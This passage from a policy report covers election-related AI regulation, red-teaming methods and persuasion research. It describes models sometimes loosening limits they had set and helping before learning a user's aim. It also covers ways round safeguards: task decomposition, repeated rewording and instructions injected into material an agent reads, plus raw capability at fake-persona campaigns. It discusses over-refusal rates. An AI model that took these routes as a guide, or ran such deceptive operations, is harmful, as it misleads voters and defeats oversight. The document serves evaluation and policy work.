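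A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55 and, according to the Commission, has to demonstrate compliance through other means. It does not have to follow the Code's particular procedure, which includes a promise to treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in every case. The Partnership takes Meta's refusal as proof that voluntary rules are the wrong instrument for elections. That goes a little far, since Article 55 is binding, but the refusal does mean that the AI Office may have to judge Meta's testing without an agreed standard.

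### Why the "high-risk" rules catch few general tools

Point 8(b) of Annex III to the AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems must test them, manage their risks and monitor them after release. On paper, these are the strongest duties, because the category explicitly covers elections and applies to systems of any size.

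The difficulty is the word "intended". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that it refers to the purpose the provider specifies, including in its advertising. It doesn't matter who uses the system or whether it changes any votes. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are intended for writing, coding and answering questions, so none of them becomes a high-risk system when someone uses it to interfere in an election.

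A second condition is that people must be directly exposed to the system's output. The rules cover a chatbot that a party builds to persuade voters, a system that targets political advertisements, and an AI application that asks people for their views and recommends a party. They do not cover a tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and send out, a tool that schedules rallies, or a neutral chatbot that gives out polling hours for an election authority.

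In the Malaysian case, the platform would probably have been high-risk if the sellers had offered it in the EU, since their documents described real-time political operations. But sellers of fake accounts are unlikely to file the required paperwork. The model that wrote much of the platform's code, however, would be outside the category. The Commission says it drew the category this way because it regards political influence as a legitimate activity that AI tools should carry out safely, and leaves foreign interference to other laws, such as the Digital Services Act.

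The draft excludes general-purpose systems that "offer sufficient safeguards against a use influencing electoral processes", such as a chatbot that says it cannot give voting advice. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voter advice tool and so as high-risk. The paper welcomes this but finds the point "somewhat buried" and wants the Commission to say which safeguards are sufficient. If the inference is right, companies would have a strong reason to make their chatbots refuse, since refusal is the easiest safeguard to demonstrate. Voters with ordinary questions about the candidates might then get less help.

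These duties do not apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU moved them to 2 December 2027 so that technical standards and guidance would be ready. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the 16 June vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review.

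According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. A party's persuasion chatbot launched in November 2027 could therefore run through later campaigns without ever meeting the rules. The same regulation made the AI Office the sole supervisor, under the AI Act, of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of AI inside designated platforms and search engines. So the AI Office will decide whether point 8(b) covers ChatGPT once that point applies.

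### The United States: letters and catastrophes

American rules on this subject are largely requests. In March 2026, Senator Warner wrote to 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). He ended the letter by saying he would "welcome" their public commitment to the measures it listed, but companies could ignore it without breaking the law. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* reported Warner's view that voluntary promises were no longer enough, though his letter could only request more of them.

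Republicans have asked similar questions. The Office of Congressman Mike Lawler's *Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) describes a letter in which one Republican and one Democrat asked seven companies how they dealt with political bias, misinformation and unreliable sources in their models. These questions relate more to honest voters' use of the models than to hostile users.

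The federal government has a voluntary scheme, under Executive Order 14409, for reviewing the most capable models before release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) criticizes the scheme's standards as opaque, but the criticism concerns how the government judges national security risks, not whether a model will write a fake notice about polling places.

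Two states have binding laws on advanced models, and neither law seems to cover election manipulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, also concerns mass casualties and damage on the scale of a billion dollars. A false message that kept ten thousand people from voting would cause neither kind of harm. SB 53 might at most help indirectly, because it forbids large developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their published safety frameworks. A company that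 chose to include elections in its framework would therefore have to be truthful about how it follows that part.

Even these laws are under federal pressure. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but it can discourage state legislatures from passing new ones, and a law on how chatbots should answer political questions would be easy to challenge.

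Many states also have laws on election deepfakes, but these mostly bind the people who make or spread the fakes. They do not require model providers to test anything. Brazil's electoral court, by contrast, has issued detailed rules on AI in campaigns.

### Would a duty to test violate free speech?

California tried to go further than most states in regulating election deepfakes, but a federal judge stopped it in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which a clone of her voice mocked her candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal. In September he signed several bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued.

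One of the laws, AB 2839, prohibited people from maliciously distributing deceptive AI content about candidates and elections in the months around a vote, and required parodists to label their work. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. He ruled that the law restricted speech based on content and that the state had less restrictive options, such as answering false speech with true speech.

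The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content. Mendez struck it down the same month under Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and did not rule on the free-speech argument. An AI company might get less protection from Section 230 because its own model generates the output.

Unlike either law, a duty to test requires a company to try certain requests on its own product and record the results, much as a carmaker crash-tests its own cars. It doesn't require anyone to take down a video or label a joke.

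But two 2024 rulings suggest that the objection would remain. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court for California found that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court reasoned that the law made companies give opinions on contested matters and act as censors for the state. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. The duties in these cases were to assess and report, not to remove content.

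A law modelled on Article 34 of the Digital Services Act would therefore be hard to defend in California. If it required companies to look for "disinformation" about candidates, publish what they found and fix it, a court could well treat it as an indirect regulation of content. A duty to test chatbots for political balance would be even harder to defend, because the government would have to define balance.

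A narrower duty is more likely to survive a legal challenge. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. If a state can ban the false flood notice, it can probably require a company to test whether its model will write one. Tests of whether a coding agent will build software for fake accounts should also be easier to defend, because they concern what the software does rather than what anyone believes. Requiring a company to give the results to a regulator in confidence would raise fewer problems than requiring it to publish its views.

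The objection to a testing duty is therefore weaker than the objection to a removal duty, and its strength depends mostly on what the law counts as a failure. But a narrow test that looked only for false voting instructions would have missed the French advertising agency's invented reporters and the Iranians' well-written opinion articles.

| Instrument | Who has to act | Testing | Monitoring | Binding? | Date |
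|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Designated platforms and search engines | Assess risks to elections; no set method | Keep mitigation effective; no set method | Yes | First services from August 2023; ChatGPT from January 2027 |
| EU election guidelines, paragraph 39 | The same services, if people can make deceptive AI content with them | Documented red teaming on elections before release, with outside experts | Metrics and continual monitoring | No, but a service that departs from them must show equal effectiveness | April 2024 |
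| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documented adversarial testing; elections not named | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents | Yes | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories, including xAI but not Meta | Scenarios and evaluations for harmful manipulation | Post-market monitoring | No; one way to show compliance with Article 55 | July 2025 |
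| AI Act, Annex III, point 8(b) | Providers of systems intended to influence votes | Testing and risk management | Post-market monitoring | Yes, once it applies | 2 December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish how they assess catastrophic risk; elections not covered | Report critical safety incidents; elections not covered | Yes | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Yes, once it applies | January 2027 |
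| Warner's letter | 17 technology companies | None | Look for impersonation campaigns that use their products | No | March 2026 |

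## How a red-team exercise for election misuse is run and scored

No law sets out how to red-team a model for elections, so companies design their own exercises. Anthropic has run one since 2023. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) describes an early version in which testers asked Claude about candidates, issues and election administration, and sent it requests that broke the company's rules, such as ones about voter suppression tactics. By April 2026, when Anthropic published *An update on our election safeguards*, the exercise also included long conversations with simulated hostile users and entire simulated campaigns.

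### Choosing the misuses and the testers

Past cases are the best source of test scenarios because they show what operators actually ask for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July to describe its testing, introduced twelve election scenarios. In some of them, the user wants to target voters by personality, get code that helps clone an elected official's voice, or package invented election claims so that they spread.

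Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, followed in September with sixteen scenarios on influence operations. These include creating networks of fictitious citizens, adapting a state's preferred narratives for new audiences, and profiling dissidents. Many of the requests look like ordinary work, such as debugging code, sorting posts or editing copy, which makes the test more like real cases such as the Malaysian platform.

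A red team needs expertise in elections, local politics and software, as well as skill at getting round refusals. A software engineer can see that the model wrote the false notice about flooded polling places, but a county election official can tell whether residents would believe it, and someone who has worked on campaigns knows which similar requests are routine. A team testing for Malaysia would need people who read Malay and know the country's politics, and a programmer who can give a coding agent a realistic project.

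### Writing requests in pairs

Anthropic's April test has 600 prompts modelled on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half are harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. The test includes legitimate prompts because a model that refused everything political would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

The most informative pairs contain similar prompts. For the harmful prompt, a tester might request a text message telling voters in the eastern half of the county that voting has moved to Wednesday, and for the legitimate one, a text reminding them that it is on Tuesday. To sort these correctly, a model has to distinguish them by meaning. A keyword filter could do just as well if the harmful prompt mentioned "disinformation" and the legitimate one was for a get-out-the-vote poster.

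A red-team exercise should score over-refusal separately because it harms people with legitimate requests. A candidate who can't afford a speechwriter loses more from a refusal than a rival who can.

Whether a prompt tests for misuse or over-refusal depends on the provider's rules, which change. In 2024 Anthropic banned the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, so Claude was supposed to refuse requests for campaign material. Two years later, such requests count as legitimate. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company still bans scaled campaign messaging, including images and video, but campaigns may use its tools for internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation and administrative work. A request for fifty versions of a candidate's leaflet could therefore be a fair test of over-refusal at one company and of misuse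 at another.

In May Anthropic added a set of ambiguous prompts that belong in neither half and had reviewers judge the answers. In one, a user wants a mock disinformation text message for a political science seminar, together with the rebuttal that a civil society group would publish. In another, a speaker at a security conference wants to copy the look of a state's election results page for a labelled demonstration. Claude Opus 4.8 often offered a limited alternative, such as an example unconnected with any real candidate. When a user asked for a message to voters that contained wrong election information, the model corrected the error, warned of a legal problem and wrote the message. The reviewers would have preferred it to ask for more context first.

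### Single prompts and long conversations

Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the 600 single prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. This combined score doesn't distinguish harmful answers from wrongful refusals. Anthropic separated the two in May. Without the standing instructions (the "system prompt") that the company adds on its own website, Sonnet 4.6 gave a harmful answer about once in 900 tries and refused no legitimate requests. With those instructions, Opus 4.7 wrongly refused 0.67% of legitimate requests, or two in 300.

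Conversations are harder for the models. Anthropic's policy experts first write a description of a user, including their aims and tactics. Another model then plays this user, revealing the deceptive purpose or escalating over several turns. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. In the April tests of influence operations, Opus 4.7 passed 94% of these conversations and Sonnet 4.6 passed 90%.

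The testers run each of the twelve election scenarios ten times with different users and conversation lengths, for 120 conversations in total. In Anthropic's September results, Mythos 5.1 passed 90% without the system prompt, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 passed 91%, and Mythos 5 passed 93%. These newer models scored below Opus 4.7's 94%, but the results don't establish a decline because the April conversations used other scenarios.

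The same models declined at least 99.67% of the harmful single prompts. Testing only single prompts would therefore have missed most of the failures. Reviewers who read Mythos 5.1's conversations on various harmful subjects noticed that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened a limit it had already set.

The scoring has a gap, though, because all twelve election scenarios involve a possible violation, and a model that ended every political conversation at the first turn would pass them all. Anthropic credits Opus 5 for declining to write tweets in which invented people react to a debate, since these could serve as templates for fake grassroots support. The refusal is reasonable, but a satirist or a drama teacher might make the same request. So the test conversations need legitimate counterparts, just as the single prompts do.

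### Simulated campaigns

In the agent test, the model gets tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results on several simulated social media platforms. It then has to run a campaign over several simulated weeks while the platforms ban accounts and limit how often it can post. In one scenario, the goal is to use fake grassroots activity to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate. In the other, it is to find and inflame divisions between demographic groups.

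Models with their safeguards in place refused nearly all of these requests. To measure raw capability, the testers also use a version with little or no training to refuse. Raw capability matters because safeguards sometimes fail and anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model.

Anthropic first ran the test for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. It scored each campaign against 70 criteria, such as whether a fake person's posts appeared at realistic times for the place where that person supposedly lived. According to the April post, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks when tested without safeguards. This result appears to be based on an average of the two scenarios, since neither model reached half on polarisation, and Opus 4.6 also exceeded half on voter suppression.

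In July Anthropic made the simulation harder. The model now has to find phone numbers and email addresses before it can open accounts, and the operator may change the campaign's objective halfway through. Anthropic also replaced the percentage with a score out of 32 and now reports the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

| Model, without safeguards | Version of the test | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
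|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | April to May | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | April to May | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | April to May | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | April to May | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | April to May | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | From July | 21.0 of 32 | 24.0 of 32 |
| Sonnet 5 | From July | 18.5 of 32 | 22.0 of 32 |
| Mythos 5 | From July | 24.0 of 32 | 23.5 of 32 |
| Opus 5 | From July | 23.5 of 32 | 26.0 of 32 |
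| Mythos 5.1 | From July | 29.5 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Opus 4.8 improved on earlier models almost entirely in coping with suspensions and avoiding detection, and the quality of its posts hardly changed. This fits the real cases, where distribution was the main obstacle.

Mythos 5.1 came close to the maximum score less than six weeks after the harder version of the test appeared. Its score was also in the range that Anthropic associates with the second of its two risk tiers for manipulation. A model reaches that tier if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build trust with people and change their beliefs over time. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test can no longer distinguish between models near the threshold, and because Claude simulates the people the campaign targets.

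Both reasons are fair, but the company still has no working measure of the capability it set out to limit. The median may also understate the danger, because an operator who runs eight campaigns can keep the best one.

Safeguarded models almost always refused, essentially from the first turn, because both scenarios are such clear violations. This is only limited reassurance, since an operator who assigned the same campaign piece by piece, under an innocent description, might get much more help.

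### Grading the answers

Many answers fall between refusal and full compliance. In one of Anthropic's September conversations, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. Mythos 5.1 declined each time, but in doing so described how someone could construct such a list. A grader who looks only for "I can't help with that" would pass this answer. Under the criteria for the new influence-operation scenarios, partial help towards a harmful result counts as harmful.

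Other mixed answers deserve a passing score. When a user asked for a scene in a novel where someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places, the model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, because the script would work just as well on real voters. The user still got most of what they needed.

Since graders can disagree about such cases, it helps to have two people mark a sample separately and to publish how often they agreed. The same applies when a model does the grading. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers, a measured failure rate of 6% means the real rate is 12%.

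Updating a test can also change a model's score even when the model stays the same. Fable 5 declined 99.33% of harmful election prompts in the July results and 100% in the September results. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its evaluations.

### How much the percentages prove

A model can score perfectly on 300 harmful prompts and still fail on others. If it gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of such prompts, its chance of passing all 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so a perfect score rules out failure rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives approximately the same limit. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

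Mythos 5.1 had one failure in 300, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%. The difference between 99.67% and 100% is therefore no reason to prefer one model to another. Anthropic prints a margin of error beside the lower score but not beside the perfect ones, which could make readers think that 100% is exact.

The same arithmetic applies to over-refusal. A model that refuses none of 300 legitimate requests in testing may still refuse 1% of such requests in real use. If voters and campaigns make a million of them before an election, the model would wrongly refuse 10,000.

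These limits hold only for prompts like the ones in the test. Real operators choose the requests most likely to work, and they try more than once. If a model mishandles 6% of hostile conversations, as Opus 4.7 did, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.94^10, or about 46%. After 38 attempts, it is over 90%. At Sonnet 4.6's rate of 10%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%.

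But real attempts are rarely independent. If the 6% came from a few scenarios that always failed, an operator with one of those goals would succeed on the first attempt, while someone with a different goal could try all week without succeeding. The 46% figure is also too low if the operator improves by learning from each refusal, and too high if the provider bans the account after three attempts.

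Tests of another weakness show that failures can cluster strongly in certain scenarios. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hid malicious instructions in material that a coding agent reads, and made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. According to Anthropic, about 9% of the attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, with an older model answering most of the requests in its place. In nine of the scenarios, every attempt failed. If each attempt had independently had a 9% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario.

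Clustering also makes the 120 election conversations less informative than they seem, because they come from only twelve scenarios. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of conversations, *m* is the number per scenario, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *ρ* were 0.3, the 120 conversations would provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the margin of error around a score of 91% would grow from about 5 percentage points to about 10. Testers running 120 conversations would usually learn more from 60 scenarios run twice each than from twelve run ten times each.

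### Fixing and retesting

A provider can respond to a failure by retraining the model, changing its system prompt, adding a classifier, or changing how it handles suspicious accounts. Changing the system prompt is probably quickest. In Anthropic's September tests on single harmful prompts of all kinds, the system prompt used on its website raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless answers from 94.67% to 99.53%. It also raised the rate of wrong refusals from zero to 0.34%, which a provider would have missed if it had retested only the harmful prompts.

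The system prompt did not clearly help with election conversations. Fable 5.1 passed 88% of them with the prompt, and the same underlying model passed 90% without it. Adding the prompt lowered Sonnet 5's pass rate from 91% to 87%, left Opus 5's at 91%, and raised Fable 5's from 88% to 93%. Most of these changes are within the margin of error. A company that wants to improve this score may have to retrain the model or rely on monitoring.

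Retesting needs new prompts, because a fix may work only for the wording that exposed the problem. Some prompts should also stay private, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. The retest also has to be large enough to detect an improvement. Testers would need about 750 independent conversations before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of confirming that a fix cut the failure rate from 6% to 3%.

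Any new model or system prompt that comes out shortly before the vote needs a retest of its own.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal prevents harm only if the operator can't get the same result another way, so a 94% pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that 94% of harm was prevented.

Testers can try to get around a model's safeguards by breaking a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The clearest published example comes from computer security. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. Requests that stated the objective triggered the safeguards. But in ten sessions, the testers obtained pieces that Anthropic's rules each allow, such as explanations and small utilities. Six of these sessions led to no working attack. In the other four, the testers got one with help from a weaker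 model, which supplied the critical steps.

An influence operation is easier to split up than a software attack because its parts don't have to fit together as precisely. A translation, a spreadsheet of voters and a posting tool might come from three different companies, and each company could report that it had refused every harmful request.

A refused operator can also switch to another tool. Suppose 100 operators ask for fake personas, the model refuses 94 of them, and 80 of those get equally good personas from an open-weight model. The refusals have then stopped at most 14 operators. Refusals also slow operators down and may lead them to make mistakes that reveal the operation. A laboratory test can't measure how many operators switch tools, how much time they lose, or whether they make such mistakes.

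Anthropic also does not list the languages it uses for its election prompts. It runs its general set of harmful and legitimate prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. That set does not cover Spanish, Portuguese or Malay, although the Dark Clark operation worked in Latin America, Brazil had an election in 2026, and the platform aimed at Malaysia was one of the company's own cases.

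Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 gave fewer harmful answers in Hindi than in English, but wrongly refused 1.11% of legitimate requests in Hindi and 0.39% in English. Results for Mythos Preview hardly differed between languages. Weak language skills may therefore hurt honest users as well as help hostile ones. These scores cover every kind of harm, though, and are little evidence of whether a model would recognise a local slur or a fake notice in the style of a particular election authority.

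### Image and voice generators

Testers of image and voice tools have to judge whether a person would take the result for a real photograph or recording. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried 40 election prompts on each of four image generators for *Fake Image Factories* (2024) and got misleading pictures in 41% of the 160 attempts. The generators were better at blocking pictures of candidates than pictures of supposed election fraud. A few months later the group tested six voice-cloning tools on well-known politicians, and about 80% of 240 attempts produced a convincing clip.

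Every tool in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests produced at least one convincing fake, which suggests that little has improved overall. But the two groups used different prompts and tools, so their results do not measure a trend.

OpenAI's change before the midterms is an exception. On 20 October 2026, the company announced that it now responds to requests for images of election interference, or images that may discourage voting, with cartoon-like illustrations. The aim is to make people less likely to mistake an imagined scene for evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary. The cartoons that the Brennan Center got from ChatGPT that month are consistent with this change.

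The change makes scoring more complicated, because a cartoon of a worker stuffing a ballot box is neither a refusal nor a usable fake photograph. A sensible scheme would count the cartoon as a pass if the request was harmful, and would score it on whether the user could still do their job if the request was legitimate. A political cartoonist could, but a trainer who wanted a realistic picture to teach poll workers about fraud might not be able to.

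Stylised images also protect only against requests that the system recognises. Someone who wants to support the false notice about flooded polling places could ask for a photograph of a flooded school without mentioning voting. The notice itself is a document whose effect depends on its letterhead and wording. Test designers should include fake documents and innocent-looking scenes as well as pictures of ballots. They should also take each image to a second tool, since the Brennan Center used two tools to make its picture of mail-ballot tampering.

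A good test of voice tools would cover local officials as well as presidents. A tool that blocks a list of famous voices may still clone a county clerk's, which is the voice that matters in the flood example. The legitimate counterparts would include a candidate cloning their own voice to record a message in another language.

### Is it security theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and their colleagues criticized loosely defined red teaming as security theatre, and their criticism applies well to elections. A company can choose easy misuses, test them in English, count refusals, and announce a score near 100%.

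But this is an argument against vague exercises. A regulator or customer can specify the scope of the testing, the testers' access and the follow-up. For a national election, the terms might look like this.

| What to specify | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Misuses | All seven documented kinds, with many different scenarios for each |
| Languages | Every language in which the election authority informs voters, with native speakers writing the prompts |
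| Access | The product as the public gets it, and a safeguard-free version |
| Effort | At least 20 business days and a minimum number of attempts per scenario |
| Legitimate requests | As many as harmful ones, in conversations too, with a limit on wrong refusals |
| Grading | Partial help counts as a failure; two people mark a sample separately |
| Follow-up | A deadline for each fix, a retest with new prompts before the vote, and a public list of what remains unfixed |

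Testers might work through such a list and look no further, so they should spend part of their time on unscripted attempts. The requirements would also be expensive for a small company, so it makes sense to scale them to the number of users and to what the product can do.

More specific reporting is possible, because Anthropic already does it for its computer security tests. It names the outside companies, gives the number of requests they sent, and describes the attempts that partly succeeded. For the first campaign test, Anthropic reports only that independent external evaluators reached consistent results, without their names or numbers. The computer security tests also use an automated attacker, a model without safeguards that can make 400 calls, see when the safeguards block it, and go back to try another route. An election exercise could use the same design.

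The follow-up is the hardest part to settle, because someone has to decide in advance which result would delay a release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 after a campaign test it called inconclusive, while it worked on stronger safeguards and a better test. The decision is defensible because the released model refuses these campaigns when asked for them openly. It would be easier to judge if Anthropic had also tested the safeguarded model on a disguised campaign split into ordinary tasks, and set a score that would have delayed the release.

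## Measuring how far a model can change votes

A model can pass every refusal test and still change votes, because most political conversation is allowed. A voter who asks a chatbot for the best case for a candidate breaks no rule. If the answers change minds, and one model can hold millions of these conversations at once, the effect comes from replies that a red team would score as passes. Evaluators have to measure persuasion on people, because they can't tell how persuasive the replies are from reading transcripts or from a simulation like Anthropic's, in which Claude plays the campaign's targets.

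### The standard experiment

Researchers ask volunteers to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They randomly assign each person either to talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Everyone rates the statement again afterwards, and in some experiments they rate it once more a month later. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in the later ratings to the conversation rather than to something else, such as that week's news.

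The effect is the treated group's average rating after the conversation minus the control group's. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot that argues for a county bus tax, and a control group of 1,000 talks to one about cooking. Both groups initially rate the tax 45 on average. Afterwards the first group averages 56 and the control group 47, so the effect is 9 points, not the full 11 points that the first group rose. If the averages a month later are 50 and 47, a third of the effect has lasted.

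Someone who moves nine points on this scale, from 20 to 29, still opposes the tax, while someone who moves from 48 to 57 has probably changed sides. Nine points therefore do not mean nine extra votes per hundred people, so the researchers also have to ask people how they would vote. If 44% of the first group and 41% of the second would now vote for the tax, the effect on votes is 3 percentage points.

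### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments of this kind appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a set position. Participants could leave after two turns but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

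Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across the conditions they tested. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more than the message did. A month after talking to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Further training after the initial build made more difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. A rule requiring persuasion tests only for new models would not have covered the March update.

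The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, level with or slightly ahead of the older GPT-4o. So an operator can get a persuasive chatbot without a frontier model or anyone's permission.

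Personalisation, which meant giving the model a person's views and demographic details, raised the effect by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1 point. This is mildly reassuring about the kind of voter profiling the Malaysian platform offered, although profiles also help an operator decide whom to contact.

The most effective instruction was to use lots of facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims persuaded more people, but the claims became less reliable. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate with the facts instruction and 78% with the other instructions.

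Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. A safeguard that filtered out every false statement might therefore leave most of the persuasive effect in place.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise the effect to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. This chatbot would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

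### Voters in three countries

Changing someone's opinion on an issue may not change their vote. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* the same month, tested chatbots that argued for real candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

In the US experiment, 2,306 participants each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations shifted candidate preference by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and that about a third of the shift remained after a month. The effect reached double digits on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

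Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for the named candidate with those whose chatbot argued for the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
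| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures overstate what one chatbot can do, because they combine one chatbot's effect in favour of a candidate with the rival chatbot's effect against that candidate. The Harris chatbot moved people 2.1 percentage points towards Harris compared with their answers before the conversation, and the Trump chatbot moved people 1.4 points towards Trump. The chatbots also made their candidate's existing supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote, by about 2 points compared with the rival's chatbot. Most participants had already said they were 100% certain to vote, so there was little room for a larger increase.

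In Canada, when Lin and colleagues told the Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts, its gain fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. In Poland, they found no significant difference in vote choice between chatbots that used facts and those that didn't.

In all three countries, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stick to facts. Even if a provider makes its model argue equally hard for both sides, the model could therefore still mislead people more often when it argues for one of them. A test of political balance that counted only arguments would not detect this.

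Studies published in 2026 had similar findings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots from four companies and found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be the most persuasive.

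### Why an election is harder to move

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Real voters can close the chat window, and they also hear from the other side. Much of the effect fades within a month. Many voters decide long before the campaign ends, which may be why the effects were much smaller for Harris and Trump than for the ballot measure.

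The best evidence on this gap comes from a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published on 25 November 2026. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After the participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

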